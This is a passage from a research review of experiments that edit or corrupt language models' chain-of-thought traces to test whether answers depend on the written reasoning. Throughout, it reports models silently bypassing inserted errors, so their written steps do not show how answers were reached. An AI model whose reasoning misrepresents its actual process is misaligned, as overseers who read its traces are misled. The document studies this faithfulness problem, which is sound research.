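| TabFact | 9 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CRUXEval | 9 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

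These come from each model's individual scores because the paper's summary figures do not always match them. For example, the paper reports an average F_Strong of 0.27 for the eight smallest models on AVeriTeC, but their individual scores average 0.48.

TabFact has the smallest gap but probably the worst results. A gap can't be larger than F_ID, so a model that is rarely consistent before the edit can't have a large one. Gemma-2 2B, for example, scores 0.04 before the edit and 0.02 on both together, so its gap is only 0.02. Models also match the edited queries more often than their own, perhaps because many of their own queries don't run and the corrected ones do.

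Some low scores may have little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.2 3B has an accuracy of zero on TabFact, where every answer is either true or false and guessing would be right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not read the format of the model's replies. These measures count such replies as inconsistent.

The code results are harder to dismiss. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the test, has the highest accuracy on CRUXEval, at 71%, and an F_ID of 0.74. After an edit, it gives the implied answer in only 16% of cases. Llama-3.1 70B is less accurate but drops only from 0.60 to 0.47. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace should record y = 4 and the function should return 8. The experimenters change the 4 to 7, so the target becomes 14. But the model can still see the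 code and the input, and if it can work out three lines of Python without the trace, it will return 8. The large Qwen model probably does bypass the trace here, but it is also giving the right answer to the question about the code, which is the same problem as in the pens example.

Somov and colleagues found that models were generally easier to mislead with an error than to put right with a correction. This is a problem for a teacher or doctor who wants to fix a model's mistakes. However, the errors go into structures the model got right, while the corrections go into structures it got wrong, where it has presumably misread the student's answer and may misread it again when giving the grade. A correction can also change several marks at once. Adding a further error to some of the wrong structures would help show how much of the asymmetry comes from the difference in cases.

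### Could the models compute the rule?

A model can miss the target because it cannot compute C, or because it bases its decision on the question instead of the structure. To find out which, Somov and colleagues gave the models C as a tool. The model had to write a tool call containing the list of True and False marks instead of writing a grade, and a program added up the marks. After an edit, a model passed if it put the edited list in the call.

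This removed most of the gap across the eight models and three benchmarks reported. Every gap fell to 0.03 or less on AVeriTeC and to 0.04 or less on TabFact. On RiceChem, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had gaps of 0.02 or less, but Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B had one of 0.18. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational.

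The test does not support that conclusion. A model that could not count would pass because the program counts for it, and so would a model that could count but always graded from the student's answer, provided it copied the list when asked for a list. The gap would close in either case. The tool call does test whether the model copies the edited list, since a model could have put an original mark back, and few did. But the decision now depends on the list because the experimenters set it up that way, so we learn little about what the model relies on when it makes the decision itself.

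The tool is good engineering, because a teacher who corrects a rubric can be fairly sure that the grade will match it. But the tool doesn't make the rubric itself any better. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 49% to 28% on TabFact.

A more direct test would show the model the edited rubric without the student's answer and ask for the grade. If the model counts correctly then, but not when the student's answer is present, that answer must be interfering. The existing scores also provide some evidence, since counting an edited rubric is no harder than counting an unedited one, and a model that merely counts badly should do about as badly on both. This is roughly true on RiceChem, where the averages are 0.63 and 0.58. Llama-3.2 3B scores only 0.28 on its own rubrics, so bypassing isn't needed to explain why it fails on edited ones.

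On AVeriTeC, by contrast, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.55. The models have a good reason to go back to the evidence here, because the 11 that Somov and colleagues also tested without a checklist judged 82% of claims correctly that way, but only 61% when they had to fill in a checklist first. The printed instructions also tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist without saying which combinations of marks count as "Supported", so the model has to infer the rule from the worked examples in the prompt. A third possibility is therefore that a model relied entirely on the checklist but missed the target because it inferred a different rule.

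### Telling the model to obey the trace

The models may have taken the edited structure for a mistake, so Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts. In one, they warned the model that the structure might have been altered from outside and told it to prioritize the structure over the original context. In the other, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model it would be judged only on compliance with the structure.

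For the eight smaller models, they report that average F_Strong rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on RiceChem with either prompt and from 0.27 to 0.32 on AVeriTeC, but fell slightly on TabFact. They take this as further evidence that the models' main problem is computing C, and say that stronger wording soon stops helping.

Their larger models tell another story on AVeriTeC.

| Model | Standard prompt | Warning | Strongest prompt |
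|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 32B's consistency with edited checklists rose from 0.60 to 0.84, while its consistency with its own hardly changed (0.85 to 0.84). It must therefore have been able to apply the rule to edited checklists all along, and the prompt changed which source it gave priority to. Bypassing seems the better explanation for this model, and trouble applying the rule seems better for the smallest models. Qwen-3 32B's accuracy fell from 72% to 58% as it followed the edited checklists more often.

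Not every large model responded this way. Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 40% to zero with the strongest prompt, which again seems more likely to be due to unreadable output than bad judgement.

Somov and colleagues also trained two models to be more faithful using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They say this substantially improved faithfulness under intervention. For Qwen-3 8B, F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and by about 0.07 on TabFact and CRUXEval. For Llama-3.1 8B, it rose by only 0.02 on RiceChem.

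On AVeriTeC, training mostly made Qwen-3 8B agree with its own checklists. Its F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93, while its F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29. The change in the gap between the two scores is uncertain, because the passage on tools puts the original gap at 0.63 but the individual scores imply 0.41. Training did not close the gap on either figure. Checking only whether a model's answers agree with its reasoning can therefore be misleading, since that agreement can improve without the model becoming any easier to correct.

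### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues cite Pearl's *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) for the causal theory behind this kind of work. Pearl's framework shows when causal effects can be worked out from non-experimental data. One of its tools is the front-door criterion. The usual example is smoking and lung cancer, where some hidden genetic factor might cause both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the genetic factor does not affect the tar directly, researchers can use measurements of tar to estimate the effect of smoking without measuring the genetic factor.

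It is easy to see the attraction for language models, with the question as smoking, the trace as tar and the answer as cancer. Adapted to this case, the conditions that Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Illustrated Proof of Front-Door Adjustment Theorem*, set out are:

1. Every causal route from question to answer goes through the trace.
2. No unblocked back-door path connects the question to the trace. A back-door path is a link that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, as a link through a common cause does.
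3. The question blocks every back-door path from the trace to the answer.

If they hold, the effect of a question q on the answer is

P(A | do(Q = q)) = Σₜ P(t | q) Σ_q′ P(A | q′, t) P(q′)

where q′ runs over all the questions in the data. A language model breaks the first condition because it can still see the question when it answers. The resulting error can be total. Take a model that ignores its trace and answers entirely from the question. The inner sum then no longer depends on t and comes to the average distribution of answers, P(A), whatever q is. The formula says that the question has no effect on the answer, when in fact it has all of it.

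Several papers on reducing bias in language models use the front-door criterion anyway. *Causal Prompting* (2024) treats the trace as the mediator and leaves out any hidden common causes of the trace and other variables so that the graph meets the criterion. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) also calls the trace a valid front-door variable, but points out that the standard version assumes no observed variables interact with it. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the standard version because the query is fixed and can't be manipulated like a treatment. That seems the wrong objection, since queries are easy to rewrite. The obstacle is that the question can affect the answer directly, without going through the trace. Full mediation is a demanding assumption in other fields too, and *An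 Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that social scientists hardly ever use the criterion.

None of this damages the editing experiments, because the front-door criterion is a substitute for an experiment. Somov and colleagues can hold the question fixed, set the structure to whatever they like and read off the decision. They don't even have to worry about whether a trace the model wrote itself would have acted differently from the same trace typed in by hand. The model computes its next token from the text in its context, so with every token the same,

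P(A | Q, do(T = t)) = P(A | Q, T = t)

### Arithmetic with a known target

The idea of comparing a model's answer with a computed target is older than *Breaking the Chain*. In *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*, Tan (2023) took it from causal abstraction, a method for studying the insides of neural networks. Researchers propose a simple causal model of how a network does a task, match each variable in the model to some part of the network, and change both in the same way. If the outputs agree for all such changes, the network carries out the simple model. The matching is usually the hard part, because a network has many parts and nobody knows in advance what their values mean. Tan saw that a written trace makes it easy, since the number 120 in the text plainly corresponds to the variable with value 120.

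In one problem, the task is to count the raspberries on a bush with 6 clusters of 20 and 67 single ones. Google's PaLM Bison wrote "6 * 20 = 120" and then added 67 to get 187. Tan changed the 120 to 206, cut the trace at the end of that sentence and had the model continue. PaLM Bison then answered 273, which matches the causal model's result of 206 + 67 = 273.

Tan did this for 27 problems from GSM8K, with up to ten new values for each number and more than 1,300 edits per model. Tan edited the problem to change the numbers given in it and edited the trace to change intermediate results.

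| Model | Accuracy on all of GSM8K's test problems | Answer matched after editing the problem | Answer matched after editing the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 94.8% | 60.3% |
| PaLM Bison | 65.9% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Cohere Command | 31.7% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

The edits to the problem show roughly how often each model can work out the right answer from new numbers, which the tool experiment could not isolate. Cohere Command and PaLM Bison do almost exactly as well with an edited trace as with an edited problem, so most of their failures are probably bad arithmetic. GPT-3.5 is the best of the three at following a changed problem but the worst at following a changed step, so its failures need another explanation.

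Tan found that when an edit left the answer unchanged, GPT-3.5 had often continued as though the edited number were not there. In other cases it corrected the number. After Tan changed the price of a bottle of water to $49, for example, the model wrote "Oops" and changed it back to $2. Tan points out that the model must have processed the edited number to correct it. The number therefore influenced the text that followed, even though the edit counts as unsuccessful because the answer stayed the same.

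One way to prevent this is to use problems that the model can't solve without its trace. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication. The model began to struggle with three-digit numbers when it had to answer directly, but it was nearly perfect when it wrote out every digit and carry. They then changed one number in a trace and compared the result with a simulation. For instance, they changed the first carry from 2 to 4 in the trace for 8493 × 7. The next step became 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471, the correct result given the changed carry, instead of 59451.

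Even this model did not use all of its working. In another trace, it had to multiply 7967 by 1000 digit by digit. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9, the next digit changed as it should, but the model wrote the same product as before. It had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number. Such shortcuts were the most common type of failure in multiplication. Edits succeeded much less often there than in the other task, which was to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. A trace can therefore be necessary as a whole and still contain steps that the model does not use.

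Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built lookup chains from made-up names, so a model can't have seen the facts in training and can't answer from memory. Their results also show how much a score can depend on ability. Qwen3-1.7B reached the predicted answer after only 67.6% of text edits, about 21 percentage points less often than the larger Qwen3-4B. The smaller model's rate was above 77% for chains of two lookups and below 50% for chains of six. Even without edits, it completed only 120 of 250 chains correctly and in the required format, against 224 for the larger model. In some of its misses after an edit, it may have accepted the new name and then made a mistake later in the chain.

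### What the computed target costs

Somov and colleagues need datasets that include correct intermediate structures, and few real-world datasets do. But these structures are needed only to sort the cases and make corrections. An experimenter can flip a mark on any rubric and count again without knowing the correct marks. The function C is a harder requirement to meet, because most questions that people ask a model have no comparable function.

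When the data do not supply a structure, researchers have to build one. Tan wrote a causal model by hand for each language model's solution to each problem, and kept only the 27 problems out of 100 on which all three language models produced a fully correct trace. These are presumably among the easier problems, which a model is most able to solve without its trace. Zhu and colleagues used only synthetic problems because they found it hard to identify the intermediate results in real datasets, even in GSM8K.

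The structures are also much more rigid than ordinary reasoning. On RiceChem, the prompt supplies every rubric item, and the model fills in only True or False. In ordinary reasoning, the model also produces the steps, their wording and any revisions, and a score for counting marks on a rubric is weak evidence about these.

The method works best when experimenters can write the start of the model's reply, which most companies with closed models do not allow. Somov and colleagues therefore used 12 open models, eight of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tan did test closed models by pasting the edited trace into the prompt after the question, but Cohere Command continued the trace only when the prompt included the instruction "Continue from here".

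## Experiments that insert an error into free-form reasoning

Researchers usually test free-form reasoning, which has no rubric marks to flip, by making one sentence of the trace false and checking whether the model still reaches its original answer. They can do this with almost any question that has a short answer. But they often don't know which answer the false sentence implies, so they mostly count the answers that stay the same, which are the hardest to interpret.

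### The tests of 2023

Later experiments of this kind followed the design of Lanham and colleagues, who tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 reasoning traces per question, averaging about four sentences each. In the early-answering test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In the added-mistakes test, a second model wrote a false version of one sentence, and the first model continued reasoning from there before it answered.

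For each test, they plotted the share of answers that stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. The scores below are the areas above those curves, so a score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
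| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science sets. These rates had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning added only one point of accuracy, yet the answers were the second most sensitive to edits. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. Neither extra tokens nor hidden information in the wording therefore seems to explain the gains.

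On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, the answer changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

That conclusion treats an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the model has in effect settled on its answer. But elsewhere the paper notes that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that nobody could check the tests against independent knowledge of the model's real reasoning. The comparison between model sizes shows only that the larger model could often reach the same answer without a trace, and that model may still have used the trace when it had one.

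One of the paper's examples shows how a model could follow an inserted mistake and still give its original answer. The question says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The edited trace said 20% instead of 24%, and the model worked through to 6%. As 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, which the paper describes as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. A model that followed the mistake and then picked the nearest option would have kept its original answer, and the test would have counted it as ignoring the mistake.

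### A model may notice the error

The main objection to the added-mistakes test, raised by the pens example, is that a capable model can notice the mistake and correct it. Better models should catch more mistakes, so they may score as less faithful on this test.

If the objection is right, answers should stay the same more often when the error is easier to spot. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B, three of the leading models of the time. They used school word problems from four datasets and kept only those that a model had solved with valid reasoning. They then changed one number in the trace, cut the trace there and had the model continue. In the main comparison, they added either 1 or 101 to the same number. In the pens problem, the trace would read "3 × 4 = 13" or "3 × 4 = 113".

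They also checked by hand that each altered number would lead to a wrong answer if the model used it. A correct answer therefore meant the model had recovered from the error, which the 2023 test could not guarantee.

Three students with science or engineering backgrounds labelled the recoveries, because Yee and colleagues could not get a language model to do it accurately. The paper calls a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error. Its annotation guide also counts cases where the model redoes the calculation or writes the right number straight after the wrong one without comment, so "visible" is a better name for this group. In the remaining recoveries, which the paper calls unfaithful, the right value appeared later with no explanation in the text. The table gives the results on GSM8K as percentages of all responses.

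| Model | Error | All recoveries | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | +101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

The objection is sound. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that Llama-3 relied on its trace in 68% of cases with the small error and in 21% with the large one, even though the model and the edited steps were the same.

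Typos elsewhere in the text had a similar effect. Yee and colleagues replaced ten non-digit characters before the error, which left the arithmetic unchanged. Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from about 70% to 99%, and nearly all of the recoveries were silent. Asking the model to be careful to notice and fix mistakes raised the rate only to 77%, but the share of responses with a visible recovery rose from 3% to 16%.

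The location of the error mattered even more. GPT-4 recovered from 95% of copying errors on GSM8K, where the right number still appeared earlier in the text. It recovered from 79% of errors in a newly calculated number, but from only 26% when the same wrong number appeared twice. Using 14 consistently in the pens trace is therefore a much stronger edit than writing it once.

The same change often affected visible and silent recoveries differently. With larger errors, GPT-4 made more visible recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent ones. With repeated errors on SVAMP, another of the four sets, GPT-4's visible recoveries fell from 55% to 14% and its silent ones rose from 21% to 41%. Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms.

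That is possible, but a single mechanism could explain much of GPT-4's behaviour. The model might silently use the right number when the signs of an error are weak, and point out the error when they are strong. A larger error would then turn silent recoveries into visible ones. The paper also says that whatever raised one kind of recovery lowered the other, but in Llama-3 larger errors raised both. The results do show that unchanged answers include both kinds of recovery, in proportions that depend on the model and the edit.

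### Perturb, truncate, continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted the outcomes on a much larger scale. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, and they used GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. The procedure was:

1. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly in at least three steps.
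2. Change one step, about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the trace.
3. Delete everything after that step.
4. Have the model continue, and classify the result.

In one example, a shopper in the original trace has 5 apples and buys 3 more, for a total of 8. In the edited step, she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. If the model continues with 12 apples, the error has propagated. If it writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, that is explicit correction. If it continues with 8 apples without mentioning the error, that is silent bypass.

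On GSM8K the edits changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BBH they were false statements in words, such as a reversed conclusion or a confident claim that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. The experiment produced 21,238 continuations. Keyword rules and then a second language model sorted them into the three outcomes.

| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Error propagation | Explicit correction | Silent bypass |
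|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answer does not depend on the trace on easy tasks, but comes to depend on it as tasks get harder for the model. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where all subjects share the same format and kinds of edit. Errors propagated in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%.

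Llama-3.1 8B showed the same ordering across the three datasets at higher rates (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%), but a small DeepSeek model trained on long reasoning traces did not. Errors propagated in 2.7% of its edited traces on MMLU, a lower rate than on GSM8K, where it was less accurate. On BBH it answered 20.2% of questions correctly, yet errors propagated in only 16.8% of its edited traces, so low accuracy doesn't always come with high reliance on the trace. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to training that taught the model to check its work, and to their filter, which kept only its longer traces.

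### Silent or explicit?

Whether a continuation is classed as silent bypass or explicit correction depends almost entirely on the instructions to the judge. Jia and Mu had the judge re-sort the 15,336 continuations in which the error had not propagated, using four different prompts. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the prompt.

Much of the disagreement concerns cases where a model uses the right value without mentioning the wrong one. In one trace, an inserted step gave the value of "not(True)" as True, and the model then treated it as False. The prompt used for the main results counts this as a correction "through computation", while a stricter prompt counts it as bypass. The students who labelled GPT-4's recoveries would probably have put some of these cases in the faithful group, so the same behaviour can count for or against a model depending on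 the paper.

Two human annotators independently labelled 500 continuations as propagation, silent bypass or explicit correction. They agreed on 97.4% of the labels, and always agreed on whether the error had propagated. Their joint labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases on that question, but in only 76.0% across the three outcomes. Of 119 continuations published as corrections, they judged 86 to be silent bypass. The prompt that produced the 89.2% figure gave the labels closest to theirs. Using that prompt for the whole experiment would raise silent bypass from 45% of continuations to about 64%, and cut explicit correction from 27% to about 8%.

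The error-propagation rate was identical under all four prompts because the judge re-sorted only the cases where the error had not propagated, so the agreement isn't evidence that the rate is reliable. The human check did test its reliability, and it exposed a problem with BBH. The program that read the model's answers sometimes picked up a stray letter "A", or found no answer, and counted a correct response as wrong. In a small random sample, the published labels showed propagation in 11 of 25 BBH cases, but the annotators found it in only 6. They found it in 4 of 27 cases on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K. The order of the datasets stays the same, but the gap between BBH and MMLU is only about two answers. Some of the highest rates in BBH, such as 96.8% for naming geometric shapes, may be partly due to misread answers.

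### Is difficulty the cause?

The model can still work out the answer again from the question, which remains in its context. In Jia and Mu's apple example, it corrects the error by citing the problem, although they say that their method prevents this by making the model continue the trace instead of replying in a new turn. The high rate of bypass on GSM8K therefore shows that Gemma could recover without the edited step, but it doesn't show that Gemma had ignored the original one. If Gemma recomputes the answer only when a number looks wrong, this is preemption, and the original trace was still a cause of its answer.

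Ordinary mistakes can also inflate the propagation rate on hard tasks, because difficulty is defined by the model's own accuracy and any wrong answer after an edit counts as propagation. Suppose a model discards its trace whenever the text looks damaged and solves the question again, and that among questions it has answered correctly once, it now fails on 4% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. These rates would almost exactly match the published ones for GSM8K and BBH, even though the model never followed an inserted error.

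Jia and Mu offer some evidence against this explanation. They measured what share of the tokens found only in the false step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K the share was 38% when the error propagated and 27% when the model bypassed it. On BBH the shares were 1.7% and 0.8%. The differences are in the expected direction but small. A harmless rewording at the same point in the trace would show how many answers change after any disturbance. For arithmetic, comparing the model's answer with a computed target, as Tan did, would be even better.

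### Does the kind of edit matter?

GSM8K is both the easiest dataset in the main experiment and the only one with numerical edits, so Jia and Mu also inserted false statements about the answer into GSM8K traces and changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems. The percentages show how often the error propagated.

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
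| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They then fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, and the kind of edit accounted for 0.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column, where the kind of edit makes a difference of 46 percentage points.

The regression's setup explains most of the conflict. It treats multistep arithmetic as a separate difficulty level above the rest of BBH, and that level contains only numerical edits. The text edits on the same problems, which had a much lower rate, appear to have been grouped with the other BBH tasks. The regression therefore could not compare the two kinds of edit at the hardest level, and it attributed the whole jump to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged all of BBH into one level, the kind of edit still explained only 0.9%, and its interaction with difficulty explained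 another 2.0%. But numerical edits on harder tasks make up just 7% of the data, so even a large effect there contributes little to the total.

The effect also changes direction between tasks, which an average over all tasks hides. Numerical edits propagated less often than text edits on problems about logical expressions (by 4 points) and counting objects (by 8 points). Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number is irrelevant in these problems, whereas in arithmetic it damages the calculation.

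The claimed sixteenfold rise from GSM8K to multistep arithmetic is also partly due to which edits were pooled. Most of the numerical edits on GSM8K swapped an operator, such as plus for minus, and only 2.6% of those propagated. For edits that changed numbers by the same amount on both tasks, the propagation rate was 7.5 to 11 times as high on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K. That is still a large effect, and it hardly depended on the size of the change. Adding 1 to a number in multistep arithmetic misled the model in 68.1% of cases, and doubling it and adding 3 did so in 64.5%. The earlier models had caught larger errors much more often, but an error of 101 stands out in a school word problem, while a doubled number may not.

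Both kinds of edit propagated more often on the harder task, so difficulty does seem to matter. But a test on any one task can make the trace look either irrelevant or essential to the answer, depending on whether the edit changes a value that later steps need. Some text edits hardly test the reasoning. When Jia and Mu inserted confident statements of a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K traces, 97.7% of the continuations were empty because the model treated the statement as the end of the solution.

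### Early and late steps

Errors inserted a quarter of the way through Gemma's traces propagated in 33.5% of cases, compared with 27.4% for errors inserted halfway through and 22.5% for errors inserted three quarters of the way through. This is partly because the model has more steps left in which to use an early error. Among traces with three or four steps left to write, late errors propagated most often and middle errors least often, partly because many of the late cases came from BBH.

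In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for the point after which edits to the reasoning stop affecting the answer. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest and measured how far the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrank. They report that the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through the trace and that later steps add little or even do harm. But across three models and three tasks, only three of the nine peaks fall in that range. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories, the effect peaked at the last step for two of the models. For Gemma-2 9B on the same puzzles, corrupting a step increased the correct answer's lead on average.

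Deleting the rest of the trace also makes the scores ambiguous. A corrupted late step still has nearly all of the original reasoning before it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model barely used the step or that the earlier steps were enough to produce the answer.

Newer models can settle on an answer much sooner. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. They studied only traces that clearly helped the model. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. For Google's gemma-4-26B it often came after 13–23% of the trace, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text after it often contained many doubts and rechecks that barely changed the answer's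 probability.

Scalena and colleagues then added or subtracted up to 5 from some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This difference is not strong evidence that the later part is idle, because the two conditions also differed in how much of the trace the model could read. When the later numbers were changed, the model could still read the whole intact first part, which was enough for the answer by itself. When the earlier numbers were changed, the later part was removed, so it could not restore the answer. A run with a corrupted first part and an intact later part would test whether the later part can also support the answer. The later part does have some influence, because changing half of its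 numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

Models don't always commit to an answer early, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in written-out arithmetic, models settled on the correct answer only near the end. It used a stricter definition of settling, which excluded a correct early answer if the model would later give a wrong one. Some models could give the right answer before any reasoning but no longer could partway through. A correct answer from such a model when stopped early would not prove that it had settled on that answer.

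### Languages with less training data

If models rely on the trace when they can't easily answer without it, they should rely on it more in languages they handle less well. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) truncated traces in several languages and inserted errors into them. They found that models relied on their traces more outside English. Larger models relied on them less, which fits the 2023 results.

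Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, replaced one word of the model's reasoning with its opposite. They separated knowledge questions, such as those on world religions, which mainly test recall, from reasoning questions, which need working out and were mostly mathematical. On knowledge questions, the replacement lowered the probability of the model's answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a West African language with far less text online. Reasoning questions showed no such overall trend. They propose that a model can often recall a fact in English but in Yoruba has to rely on what it has written, while a calculation needs working out in any language.

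These percentages include very small effects, since a fall of about 1% in the answer's probability was enough to count. But the same contrast appears when only changed answers are counted. Among knowledge questions with valid responses in both languages, the edit changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models gave a valid trace and answer to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, against 97% in English. The model that made the edits also performed worse in some of the languages with less data, often changing more than one word. When Resck and colleagues kept only the edits that changed exactly one word, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The difference was more robust when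 they replaced the whole trace with dots, which needs no editing model.

Within a language, less certain answers did not depend more on the trace either. Lower certainty went with greater dependence only in the averages for whole languages, so the link may come from something else that differs between languages. Zhao and colleagues found more reliance on the trace outside English on mathematics too, possibly because the studies covered different kinds of mathematics problem and different models. Resck and colleagues tested only eight languages and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

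### Three meanings of an unchanged answer

Suppose a model still answers 17 after an edit to the pens trace. What this means depends on how it got there.

If the model writes "that should be 12" and then adds 5, it has explicitly corrected the error. It must have read the false step, as Tan pointed out about GPT-3.5's corrections, so this case is not evidence that the model ignores its trace. A supervisor can also see from the correction what happened. But the correction doesn't prove that the model used the original 12, because a model that computes 17 from the question could notice the error too.

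If the model writes "adding the 5 loose pens gives 17" straight after "3 × 4 = 14", it has bypassed the error without mentioning it. The written steps no longer lead to the answer, so the edited trace does not faithfully show how the model reached it. The original trace may still have been faithful, since the model may have switched to another route only because of the edit.

Silent bypass is common in some reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors near the start of the private reasoning that these models write before their reply. On GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often (43%) than silently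 (20%).

The models might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again in the reply. Phan and colleagues argue against this because the pattern persisted when they hid the question. That is useful evidence, but a trace often repeats the numbers in the question, so the models may still have had the information they needed. They also found that models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When the reasoning on an unedited GSM8K problem ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 5–11% of the time. Models presumably make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, which would partly explain why they recover from them less often than from inserted errors. The model also didn't generate the inserted errors, and the unfamiliar text may itself prompt a recovery.

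A model's internal activations can contain information about an error that the model doesn't write down. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell correct traces from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it ranked the correct trace higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the text. The models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for correct ones. But the internal signal did not help to fix the errors, so finding it doesn't show that it causes silent recoveries.

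The answer may also stay the same because the edited step was unnecessary. If the trace mentions that 12 is even and an experimenter changes "even" to "odd", a model that uses every relevant step will still answer 17. The answer can also survive if another step contains the value that the edit removed. In both cases, the unchanged answer is evidence only about the edited step, not the rest of the trace. Yee and colleagues first checked by hand that an error would change the answer, which rules out irrelevant steps but not duplicated values.

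## Experiments that resample the reasoning instead of rewriting it

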